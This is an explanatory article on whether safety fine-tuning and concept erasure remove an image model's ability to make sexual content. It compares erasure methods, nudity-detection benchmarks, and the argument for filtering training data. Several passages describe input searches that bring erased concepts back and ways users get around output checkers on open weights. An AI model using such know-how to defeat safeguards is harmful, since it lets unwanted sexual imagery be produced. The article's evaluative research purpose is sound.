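# Does safety training remove an image model's ability to make sexual content, and does the removal last?

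## How image models make pictures, and what it means to remove an ability

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Much of the research on making such models safe uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. Its first versions learned from subsets of a web collection of more than 2.3 billion captioned pictures. The makers of that collection had labelled the sexual images in it, but Schramowski, Brack and colleagues point out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the developers of Stable Diffusion chose to keep them. The resulting model could produce sexual images on request, and sometimes produced them when the prompt didn't ask for them.

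Developers have tried to stop image models from making sexual content by filtering the training pictures, by training the finished model further to avoid such images, and by placing checks around the model. People disagree about which of these methods work, partly because the word "remove" is ambiguous. A model that no longer draws something when asked may have lost the ability, or it may still be able to draw it if used in some other way. Telling these apart requires a rough idea of how the model makes a picture.

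### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The model has three parts.

The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, roughly one list for each word or piece of a word. According to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1* page, the first version of Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made text encoder that stayed fixed while the rest of the system was trained to make images.

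The autoencoder compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. A colour picture 512 pixels on each side holds 786,432 values, which Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces to 16,384. Rombach and colleagues used compression to save computation. Most of the information in a digital picture is fine detail that the eye hardly notices, and a model that works on the compressed version (the "latent") does not have to process that detail.

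The denoiser is the part of the model that generates the picture. During training, the developers add random noise to a compressed picture and have the denoiser predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared error of the prediction. By training on many pictures at all levels of noise, from faint speckle to pure static, the denoiser learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

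Making a new picture reverses this process. In the sequence *A-STAR* (2023) describes, the system encodes the prompt, draws a latent of pure random noise, runs the denoiser a fixed number of times to remove some of the predicted noise at each step, and passes the result through the decoder half of the autoencoder. What the model has learned about a concept is spread across its weights, not stored in a library of pictures, so nobody can simply delete it like a file.

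### How the prompt steers the picture

Text enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called a query for every region of the unfinished picture, and two lists, a key and a value, for every word of the prompt. For each region, the layer scores the query against all the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. Rombach and colleagues write the output as softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. In an *A-STAR* example with a cat and a bird, the weights for each animal's word are concentrated where that animal appears in the picture.

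The text-reading weights are the matrices that produce keys and values. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they make up 19.2 million of the denoiser's roughly 859 million weights, a little over 2% (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *VisualErase*). Editing only those matrices can break the link between a word and a concept while leaving nearly all of the weights that draw the concept unchanged.

Cross-attention on its own gives pictures that follow the prompt rather loosely. Image systems therefore add a step called guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the system combines them:

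guided prediction = e(no prompt) + w × [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Here e is the predicted noise and w is the guidance weight. Ho and Salimans removed the label from some training examples at random, so a single network learned to predict the noise both with and without a label.

Take a single one of the 16,384 values. Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.2 for it without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and that w is 7.5, the weight that Xiang and colleagues used to generate their comparison pictures. The guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7. With w = 1 it would have been 0.8, the plain prompted prediction. Guidance thus takes the difference that the prompt makes and exaggerates it, at some cost in variety. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight one lower, so their 6.5 corresponds to 7.5 here. The answer is still 4.7.)

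The formula also shows how a concept can disappear from view. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier erasure methods commonly map the unwanted concept to a fixed generic target, often an empty prompt. If the edited model predicts 0.2 for both the forbidden word and an empty prompt, the bracket is zero and guidance has no difference to amplify. The model still produces a normal-looking picture, but of something else. This can happen without any loss of knowledge in the other 98% of the denoiser.

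### Four places for a safeguard

Bui and colleagues sort existing safeguards into four groups: those that act on the training data, those that act on the finished model's weights, those that guide generation, and those that check the finished picture. Checks on the prompt belong in the last group because they also run outside the model.

Data filtering removes images of a concept from the training set before training starts. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 did this with sexual images, but the filter did not cover the data used to train the text encoder, which was already trained.

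Fine-tuning, which changes the weights of an existing model, goes by several names in the literature. Safety fine-tuning is further training of a finished model so that it stops producing prohibited content. Concept erasure is narrower and changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces one named concept, such as nudity, while keeping the rest. Both are close to unlearning, the general name for making a trained model lose knowledge or an ability without retraining it from scratch.

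A safeguard can be added to guidance as another term in the formula. In the method of Schramowski and colleagues, the denoiser makes a third prediction, for a text that lists unwanted content, and the system subtracts the difference between this prediction and the unprompted one. If the third prediction in the example above is 0.9, that difference is 0.7. With the safety term at full strength, the result becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7) = −0.55, instead of 4.7. The term applies only to values where the prompt leads towards the unwanted content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes weak guidance as insufficient and strong guidance as harmful to the picture's quality. This kind of safeguard also needs a model that can represent the content it is steering away from, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all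 such material from the training data.

Checks outside the model do not change its weights. A filter may block a prompt, or a classifier may screen the finished picture and block it.

A user's options for dealing with each of these depend on whether the model's weights are closed or open. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through a service, because it runs on the developer's computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it.

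| Safeguard | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The user cannot add training pictures, unless the service offers training | The user can train the model on new pictures |
| Fine-tuning | The user can only try other inputs that the service accepts | The user can search over any input and can train the model further |
| Guidance | The user cannot switch it off | The user can generate pictures without it |
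| Outside checks | The user can reword a request, but the checks still run | The user can run the model without them |

The lower two rows differ most between the columns. In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) note that people with access to the weights can get around both output filters and guidance, and give this as a reason for changing the weights themselves. The original Stable Diffusion came with a checker that withholds sexual images, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated pictures the checker would have blocked.

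A closed service can check both the requests it receives and the images it generates. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a commercial image service to replace a celebrity's face in a photograph with an anonymous one. The output check rejected their first attempt, and the input check rejected a reworded request. The request was harmless, so the case also shows that such checks can block too much.

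### Suppression, removal and durable removal

With these parts in place, "removing an ability" can have three separate meanings, each stricter than the one before.

- **Suppression:** the model does not produce the concept on ordinary prompts. Nothing follows about other inputs or later training.
- **Removal:** no input to the unchanged model produces the concept.
- **Durable removal:** getting the concept back by training takes about as much as teaching it to a model that never saw it.

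Suppose an open-weights model can draw Otto, an invented cartoon badger in a green waistcoat. The developer applies concept erasure, and a hundred prompts with Otto's name now produce only ordinary badgers, which shows that the edit suppressed the concept. A researcher then runs an input search, which is an automated search for a prompt or other input that makes an erased model produce the concept. The search finds a string of apparently unrelated words that brings Otto back in most pictures. The model has failed the test for removal, because the edit stopped Otto's name from producing him but left another input that still does.

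The developer tries again with a stronger edit, and this time the researcher can't find Otto by searching. The researcher then trains the model on a small set of Otto drawings, and it can draw him again after 50 steps. A comparable model whose training data never contained Otto needs 1,000 steps with the same drawings. The erased model needed only a twentieth as many steps because the edit had left some information about Otto in it, so the removal was not durable. It would have been durable if the erased model had also needed around 1,000 steps.

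That second model provides the never-seen baseline, which is the effort needed to teach a concept to a model that was never trained on it. Without this baseline, a report that a concept "came back after retraining" is close to meaningless. Any model that can draw badgers and waistcoats can learn a new badger in a waistcoat, whether or not it could once draw this one. The comparison is only fair if the two models are alike in other respects, because a model with better general skills will learn any new character faster. Building a matched never-seen model requires retraining on curated data, which Novello and Tonello call computationally prohibitive for diffusion models. A substitute that needs less computation is to teach the unedited model another concept that is new to it, but the two concepts may differ in difficulty.

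In real models, too, erasure can suppress a concept without removing it, and tests that use only ordinary prompts can miss this. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used several methods to erase ten everyday objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After one of these methods, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 3.6% of pictures from ordinary prompts. When an input search optimised the text representation to elicit the concept, the figure was 65.9%.

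Lu and colleagues also explain why the replacement picture doesn't show whether an erased model has lost a concept. When prompted for a dog, an erased model usually returns a coherent picture of something else. Diffusion models return coherent pictures even for random strings of letters, so this could happen whether the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or still has it but is diverted from using it.

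No finite set of tests can prove that an ability has been removed, because the claim covers every possible input. In the same study, after erasure with a method called STEREO, the erased concept appeared in 0% of pictures from ordinary prompts and in under 7% after either of two input searches. Lu and colleagues then gave the erased model a picture that the original model had started, with 10 of 50 steps done, and let it finish. The concept was recognisable in 21.2% of the results. The unfinished picture may already have contained part of the concept, so even a model that had never seen the concept might complete it. Checking this would again require a never-seen baseline. An unfinished picture does not always bring the concept back, though. A cruder erasure method, which also did more damage to unrelated concepts, gave 3.2% on the same test.

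Which of the three standards matters depends on what access users have to the model. Users of a closed service cannot train the model or feed it unfinished latents, so suppression that also withstands unusual prompts may be enough. For models with open weights, the relevant standards are the second and third.

### How researchers measure nudity

Researchers can easily test whether a model still draws everyday objects, because good classifiers exist for them. To test for nudity, they rely on a set of prompts and a detector, and faults in both affect the results.

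The prompts usually come from I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues compiled. They took 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected up to 250 prompts for each keyword from a public collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Removing duplicates left 4,703. They selected prompts by how closely their stored images matched the keyword, so many of the prompts look innocent, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. This makes I2P useful for testing whether a model produces inappropriate images unasked, but it also means that not every prompt leads to one.

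Most of the categories have nothing to do with sex, so even an unedited model has a low nudity rate over the full set. In Bui and colleagues' tests, the most common type of exposure appeared in just over 320 of the unedited model's 4,703 images, about 7%. A 2% score for an erased model looks less impressive compared with 7% than with 100%.

The usual detector is NudeNet, an open-source program that looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose a threshold and ignore detections below it, and this choice can matter more than the choice of erasure method. When Bui and colleagues tested one erased model, NudeNet flagged nudity in 13.84% of images at a threshold of 0.3, 9.27% at 0.5 and 1.68% at 0.8. The ranking of methods can also change with the threshold. At 0.3, an earlier method did better than Bui and colleagues' own, with 3.64%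 against 5.06%, although they describe their method's lead as consistent across thresholds.

Researchers also count different things. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia, and combined NudeNet with a second, broader classifier that they say flags some unobjectionable pictures. Bui and colleagues counted any exposed body part, including feet. Two papers that both report "NudeNet on I2P" may therefore have measured rather different things.

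The standard measure for input searches is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the search gets the erased model to produce the concept. This rate has all the detector's faults, and it also depends on what access to the model the search assumes and what counts as a success. In some of their tests, for instance, Xiang and colleagues count a success if either the ordinary prompt or the search produces the concept.

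In October 2026 the same group reported false alarms from the detector, NudeNet. They had erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their own method, VisualErase, and then searched for prompts that would still produce it. NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, but their new judge found recognisable nudity in none. The false alarms included censor-like blur, men's torsos, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets.

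Their replacement relies mainly on LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about a picture. One question is whether explicit anatomy is recognisable, and the other is about the composition as a whole. Both answers must be clearly positive, and in weaker cases NudeNet must also give a positive result with high confidence.

| Model and test | NudeNet, threshold 0.45 | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, ordinary prompts | 94.1% | 35.6% |
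| VisualErase, input search over prompts | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| VisualErase, input search without text | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| STEREO, input search without text | 97.5% | 47.5% |

The new judge has weaknesses too. Xiang and colleagues set its cut-offs on 83 labelled images and report its accuracy on those same images, where it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 true cases. With so few true cases, the real miss rate could be much higher or lower. The judge also counts strong blur as successful suppression, which favours the group's own method, VisualErase, because it sometimes produces such blur. The choice of judge hardly matters for STEREO, since the erased concept comes back in a large share of cases under both. VisualErase looks perfect under one judge, but under the other the concept comes back in up to three cases out of ten.

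## The view that fine-tuning can erase sexual content from a trained model

One argument for fine-tuning a finished model that can produce sexual images before publishing its weights is that training a new model on cleaner data is slow and expensive. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, put the computing needed to train Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours, and a developer would have to retrain for each problem found after training. The results are also hard to predict. Users complained that Stable Diffusion 2 made worse pictures, but retraining takes so much computing that it is hard to establish which missing images were to blame. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, add that web collections are so large that some unsafe images remain even after filtering.

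Filters and safety guidance require far fewer resources, but users of an open model can leave them out, so supporters of fine-tuning conclude that the weights themselves have to change. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues describe their edited model as safe to distribute and say that the edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This amounts to a claim that the edit removes the model's ability to make sexual content, and that the removal survives further training, since anyone with the weights can also train them. Their supporting experiments test something weaker, because they only examine what the edited model draws from ordinary prompts.

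Fine-tuning also takes little computing. One method needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 short training steps, with no new pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should give image models safety training before release, as they already do with language models.

### Training a model to move away from a concept

The method is called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. On their poster for the project, Materzyńska, Gandikota and colleagues describe the aim as a new model that gives a lower probability to any picture the original model associates with the concept. Write p(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a picture x, and p(c|x) for the probability that x shows the concept c. The new model should then satisfy

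new p(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c|x)^η

where η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that clearly shows the concept has a high p(c|x), so its probability falls the most.

A denoiser doesn't output probabilities. Its noise prediction does, however, indicate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces p(c|x) with quantities that the model can already compute. The result is a target for the noise prediction:

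target = e(no prompt) − η × [e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

During training, ESD applies the guidance formula with the sign reversed. This changes the model's weights, so nothing extra has to run when someone generates a picture.

Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that the developer edits. The edited copy starts a picture from the concept's name and stops partway. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the name and once without. The formula combines the two predictions into a target, and the training step moves the edited copy's own prediction for the name closer to that target. Because the training signal comes from the original model's knowledge of the concept, the developer does not have to collect sexual images.

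In the previous section's example, the original denoiser predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and guidance at weight 7.5 turned these into 4.7. With η = 1, the target for the edited model is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. If training succeeds and the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3. The prompt now lowers the value by 4.5 instead of raising it by that amount, so naming the concept pushes the picture away from that concept.

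*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as mapping the concept to a blank prompt. Strictly, that is true only at η = 0, where the target is 0.2 and the word has no effect. At η = 3, the target is −1.6 and the guided value is −13.3, so the push away from the concept is much stronger. The measurements below indicate that this also somewhat reduces picture quality.

The formula sets a target for the model's prediction when it receives the concept's name. It does not hold the unprompted prediction at 0.2, or constrain predictions for other inputs that might lead to the same pictures. The edit's effect on these other predictions therefore depends on which weights the training is allowed to change.

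### Which weights to change

ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser. ESD-u changes only the rest of the denoiser.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only in that picture, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of a picture to one another, contributed in both. Editing the cross-attention layers should therefore affect the concept when a prompt names it, while editing the other layers should affect it wherever it appears.

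The narrower edit, ESD-x, works better for erasing an artist's style. After ESD-x erased Van Gogh, his style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed elements of his style from pictures in the manner of other painters. Developers want this wider effect when they erase nudity, because Stable Diffusion sometimes produces nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-u for that purpose.

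### Calculating the edit directly

In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) calculate new weights without training, in a single step that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices that process text in cross-attention. Each matrix multiplies a word's embedding (the list of numbers the text encoder produces for it) to give a key or a value. Because this is plain multiplication, finding the best replacement matrix is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points.

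The developer makes a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to keep. For each erased embedding cᵢ, the developer also picks a replacement, and the old matrix's output for that replacement becomes the target vᵢ*. When the concept is nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. The new matrix W should minimise

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is large if an erased word still gives something other than its target, and the second is large if a kept word no longer gives its old output. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives

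W (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket on the left then gives W.

That inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together cover every direction of the embedding space. Two short lists don't, so Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues add an artificial "kept" entry for each coordinate direction. These entries also keep the new matrix close to the old one.

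This small example of the calculation leaves out the artificial entries. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that one row of the old matrix is (5, 2). The word to erase has the embedding (1, 0), so its output is 5, and the empty prompt's output is 1. A word to keep has the embedding (1, 1) and the output 7. The formula gives the new row (1, 6). The erased word now produces 1 and the kept word still produces 7, as the developer asked. But the output for a third word, which has the embedding (1, 0.5) and is on neither list, drops from 6 to 4 because its embedding is close to the erased word's.

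After a perfect UCE edit, guidance has no difference to amplify, so the erased word has no effect, whereas ESD makes the word steer the image away from the concept. UCE also leaves most of the denoiser unchanged, which limits its effect on nudity that appears without a trigger word. More recently, Novello and Tonello extended the calculation in a method called SPACE, which repeats the update in rounds and produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

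### Synonyms, traces in other words, and the choice of weights

An edit aimed at one word can miss other ways of asking for the same thing. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with ten everyday objects. After erasure with UCE, a classifier recognised the object in 13.5% of pictures when the prompt named it and 23.2% when the prompt used a synonym.

They also found that information about a concept is spread across the embeddings of other words in the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

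Their method, MACE, first removes these traces by applying a calculation much like UCE's to the surrounding words. For example, the other words in a prompt about an airplane get the keys and values they would have in a prompt about the sky. MACE then handles the concept's own word through training. A separate program marks where the concept appears in a set of generated pictures, and training reduces the word's attention weights in those regions. This training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and learns a small set of additional ones. Each erased concept gets its own LoRA, and a final least-squares step merges them into the model.

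After MACE, the figures for the ten objects were 8.5% with the name and 10.5% with a synonym, so most of the gap had closed. ESD-u had no such gap (18.3% and 16.3%), but it did more damage to the objects the model was supposed to keep.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, choose which weights to change by measuring how strongly each one affects the model's error on examples of the unwanted concept, instead of choosing by layer. They train only the more influential half. This training makes the model's prediction for the unwanted concept match its prediction for some other concept, and includes ordinary training on the remaining data to keep the rest of the model working. When they instead picked half of the weights at random in a small image model, some pictures turned into noise and unrelated classes got worse.

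Fan and colleagues judge unlearning by how closely the result matches a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. That standard is close to the baseline of a model that has never seen sexual content, but retraining was practical only for small systems, so they have no such comparison for Stable Diffusion.

### Training on preferences

The methods so far start from the name of a concept, whereas Liu and colleagues start from pairs of pictures. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique first used to train language models on human preferences. In each pair, one picture contains something unsafe and the other shows a similar scene without it. A language model writes the descriptions and the image model generates the pictures from them, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

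DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy. For each picture it asks how much better or worse than the frozen copy the new model has become at predicting the noise. Write d(safe) and d(unsafe) for the change in error on the two pictures. The loss is

−log σ(−β × [d(safe) − d(unsafe)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start both changes are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.02 and raises it on the unsafe one by 0.03. The bracket is then −0.05, and with β = 20 the loss falls to 0.31. The model thus becomes better at producing the safe picture and worse at producing the unsafe one, even though the prompt asked for the latter.

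This alone could teach the model to ignore prompts in general, so Liu and colleagues add a second copy of the loss that pairs the safe picture with the safe prompt. They train a separate LoRA for each category of harm, on 723 concepts in all, and merge the LoRAs into one. Each unit of the merged LoRA comes from the category whose LoRA responded most strongly to the largest number of test prompts.

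They state that merging the result into the model's weights makes the safety training difficult to reverse. The claim is reasonable in that a user can leave off a separate add-on but not a merged one. However, this does not show how the merged model would respond to further training.

*SafeText* (2025) fine-tunes the text encoder so that unsafe prompts no longer produce harmful images, and reports better results than six other alignment methods. It leaves the denoiser, which generates the images, unchanged.

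### Nudity on ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion

The early results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 4,703 I2P prompts, with NudeNet as the detector. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues counted the pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, but did not state the detection threshold. The original model produced 796 such pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417 (48% fewer), and the model edited with ESD-u at η = 1 produced 134 (83% fewer).

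This comparison did much to support the view that fine-tuning works better than filtering, but it doesn't isolate the effects of the two methods, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained separately and may differ from version 1.4 in other ways that affect the count. The 134 pictures also count against the claim of removal, since they mean that about one ordinary prompt in 35 still led to a picture that NudeNet flagged. Some of these were probably false alarms, because Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues checked one category by hand and found NudeNet flagging body parts that weren't there.

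Lu, Wang and colleagues later compared several methods, using a threshold of 0.6. They counted detections, and one picture can have several.

| Model | All detections | Change | Female breasts and all genitalia | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | – | 291 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 586 | −21% | 188 | 14.87 | 31.53 |
| ESD-x | 315 | −58% | 114 | 14.41 | 30.69 |
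| UCE | 182 | −76% | 44 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| ESD-u | 123 | −83% | 32 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| MACE | 111 | −85% | 25 | 13.42 | 29.41 |

The total includes feet, stomachs and armpits, so the fourth column counts only the more explicit categories. Detections in those categories fell by more than the total did, with reductions of 85% for UCE, 89% for ESD-u and 91% for MACE. Feet account for 39 of the 111 detections that remain after MACE. The model trained on filtered data in the table is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which used a less aggressive filter than 2.0.

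For ESD-u, a second team found the same 83% reduction as the method's inventors, using a different way of counting. But Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind ESD, reported a reduction of only 64% for ESD-u on the same prompts. For their own method, UCE, they reported 49%, where Lu, Wang and colleagues found 76%. A model they had edited with UCE for several purposes at once, including the removal of artists' styles, reached 58%. Differences in threshold and in what counts as a case can shift a NudeNet score considerably, and they are a more likely explanation for the gap than deliberate flattery, since inventors rarely report a weaker result for their own method than their rivals do.

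Fan and colleagues report that SalUn left fewer detections than ESD in every category of body part on the same model and prompts. They also tested how well ESD erases objects, and their results were far better than the original ones. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues had found that after they erased each of ten objects with ESD-u, a classifier still recognised the object in 12.6% of pictures on average, and a church in 54.2%. For the same ten objects, Fan and colleagues got 0.6% on average and 1.4% for the church. Evidently, two teams can apply a method with the same name and get models that behave quite differently.

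All these tests use ordinary prompts, so they measure suppression. The methods do suppress sexual content, and they do it better than the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2 did. But the figures vary so widely that a difference of a few points between two methods means little. Researchers have since built erasers meant to withstand input search or retraining, but these tests cannot assess that resistance.

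### The cost to other images

The last two columns of the table show side effects on harmless pictures, measured using captions of everyday photographs from a collection called COCO. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better.

Fine-tuning seems to worsen FID only slightly, and sometimes improves it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that ESD-u improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, while the stronger setting, η = 3, worsened it to 17.27. They suggest that FID may have improved because COCO contains no nudity and the edited model also avoids it. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that ESD-u worsened FID by about one point, and that fine-tuning has no consistent effect on FID or CLIP score. Their own method, MACE, has the best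 FID in their table but the lowest CLIP score, almost two points below the original model's. Its pictures therefore look realistic but follow their captions less closely.

Averages over everyday photographs can also hide damage to particular subjects. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-u to erase one of ten objects, the classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on average, and to 49.4% when the erased object was the French horn. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues saw no loss on the other objects with UCE. They could also erase 100 artists with little effect on COCO pictures, but erasing 500 raised the FID from about 14 to 72, and the pictures no longer matched their captions.

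To find out which other concepts erasure damages, Bui and colleagues erased 25 objects one at a time, from five families such as dogs and musical instruments, and tested how well the model still drew the rest. Erasing one breed of dog made the model worse at drawing other breeds but left most of the other families unaffected. The model got worse at drawing a bell cote and an oboe whichever object was erased, and the original model already drew both poorly. They saw the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

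The choice of replacement concept also affects whether the unwanted concept is erased and how much other concepts are harmed. Mapping a dog breed to a similar breed did less harm to other concepts than mapping it to an empty prompt. Mapping it to a synonym did the least harm but failed to erase the breed. Bui and colleagues therefore developed a method that searches for a replacement close to the unwanted concept but not a synonym for it.

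When they erased nudity, the 25 objects hardly changed apart from the two weak ones. But none of the 25, which include trucks and churches, is closely related to nudity. If the pattern holds, the damage would fall on subjects such as swimmers, classical sculpture and medical drawings, and neither this test nor an average over COCO would reveal it. In the table from Lu, Wang and colleagues, MACE reduced detections of bare stomachs from 170 to 19 and of armpits from 148 to 17, which may be a sign of such damage. Some of those detections will have been in nude pictures, but others may have been in pictures of people in sportswear, and the counts don't separate the two.

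### Models that don't use diffusion

In 2026, researchers were still testing new erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Some newer image models do not make pictures by removing noise. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these, a visual autoregressive model called Infinity-8B. Such a model builds a picture from tokens, units chosen from a fixed set, much as a language model builds text from pieces of words. It starts with a single token for the whole picture, then adds finer and finer grids of tokens. The version studied generates a picture in ten stages.

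When they applied erasure methods for diffusion models to all ten stages, the model produced broken pictures. They attribute this to how the model chooses tokens. At each position, it assigns a probability to every option and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Normally one option, or a few, has nearly all the probability. An ESD-style edit pushes the model away from its usual predictions without giving it a clear alternative, so the probabilities even out. If four options at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% all become 25%, the draw is close to a blind guess, and thousands of such guesses ruin the picture.

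Yang and colleagues then measured how much new attention each stage added to the prompt's words. The first stage added by far the most, and the next three added almost nothing. For the unwanted concept, the later stages added about a ten-thousandth as much as the first. They conclude that the first stage determines the picture's content and the rest only fill in detail. They call this an axiom, but it is better read as a hypothesis, because attention shows which words a stage responds to but doesn't prove that a later stage can't bring a concept back.

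Their method, SACE, edits only the first stage. It penalises the model when the probabilities become too even, and adds a term that preserves the model's behaviour on a matching harmless prompt. To test it, they generated 100 pictures with each method from the same prompts and asked 200 people whether each picture contained nudity. They also ran NudeNet on pictures from the I2P prompts. They limited the older methods in the table below to the first stage too, because those methods didn't produce meaningful pictures otherwise.

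| Model | Judged nude by people | Sensitive detections, I2P | Other body parts, I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-8B, unedited | 97.7% | 282 | 529 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| SACE | 17.5% | 71 | 375 | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| ESD-x | 7.2% | 77 | 176 | 52.2 | 27.1 |
| UCE | 51.7% | 233 | 463 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| S-VARE | 80.9% | 152 | 270 | 22.0 | 31.6 |
| ESD-u | 81.7% | 350 | 574 | 40.9 | 30.5 |

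The methods rank differently on Infinity-8B than on Stable Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion, ESD-u was the preferred variant for removing nudity and clearly outperformed ESD-x. On Infinity-8B, ESD-u left more sensitive detections than the unedited model had, and it also damaged picture quality. Human judges rated ESD-x best at suppressing nudity, but its FID more than doubled. UCE removed 17% of the sensitive detections on Infinity-8B, whereas it had removed three quarters of the detections in the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

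Yang and colleagues also differ from earlier researchers in counting detections of feet, stomachs, armpits and buttocks as harmless content that the model should keep, so a higher count is better. Lu, Wang and colleagues had included the same categories in the total that an eraser should reduce. Removing every bare stomach would therefore improve a model's score on Lu, Wang and colleagues' measure but worsen it on Yang and colleagues'.

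SACE offers the best balance in the table, though human judges still found nudity in about one picture in six, even with ordinary prompts. It did worse with objects. After it erased churches, a classifier still found a church in 65% of the pictures, compared with 97% before. The comparison with S-VARE, an earlier eraser for this type of model, needs some caution because S-VARE's code was not public. Yang and colleagues had to rebuild it, and their version may perform worse than the original.

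## The view that sexual content must be kept out of the training data

The erasers compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Infinity-8B left some nudity even with ordinary prompts. Supporters of data filtering expect this, because an eraser works on a model that has already learned to draw sexual content and has to block every way the model can still produce it. They argue that a model that never saw such pictures has no hidden ability that an input search could find or a user with the weights could uncover. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that others have called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities.

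OpenAI made a related argument in June 2022, when explaining how it had prepared the training data for its image model DALL·E 2. It said a filter should remove too much rather than too little, because a developer can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget is much harder. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which made Stable Diffusion 2, similarly said that content is difficult to remove from a trained model and much easier to add, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

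Filtering before the first training run also avoids most of the objection about cost, because the developer has to pay for that training anyway and filtering adds little more than the work of running a classifier over the pictures. The objection still applies when a developer finds a problem in a finished model.

### What has to be true for filtering to work

The argument has three premises, and each could fail while the others hold.

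| Premise | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| The filter finds nearly all instances of the concept | Counts of what detectors miss in large collections |
| The model cannot assemble the concept from the pictures that remain | Prompting models that learned from filtered data |
| Teaching the concept to the model anew is costly | Further training of filtered image models and filtered language models |

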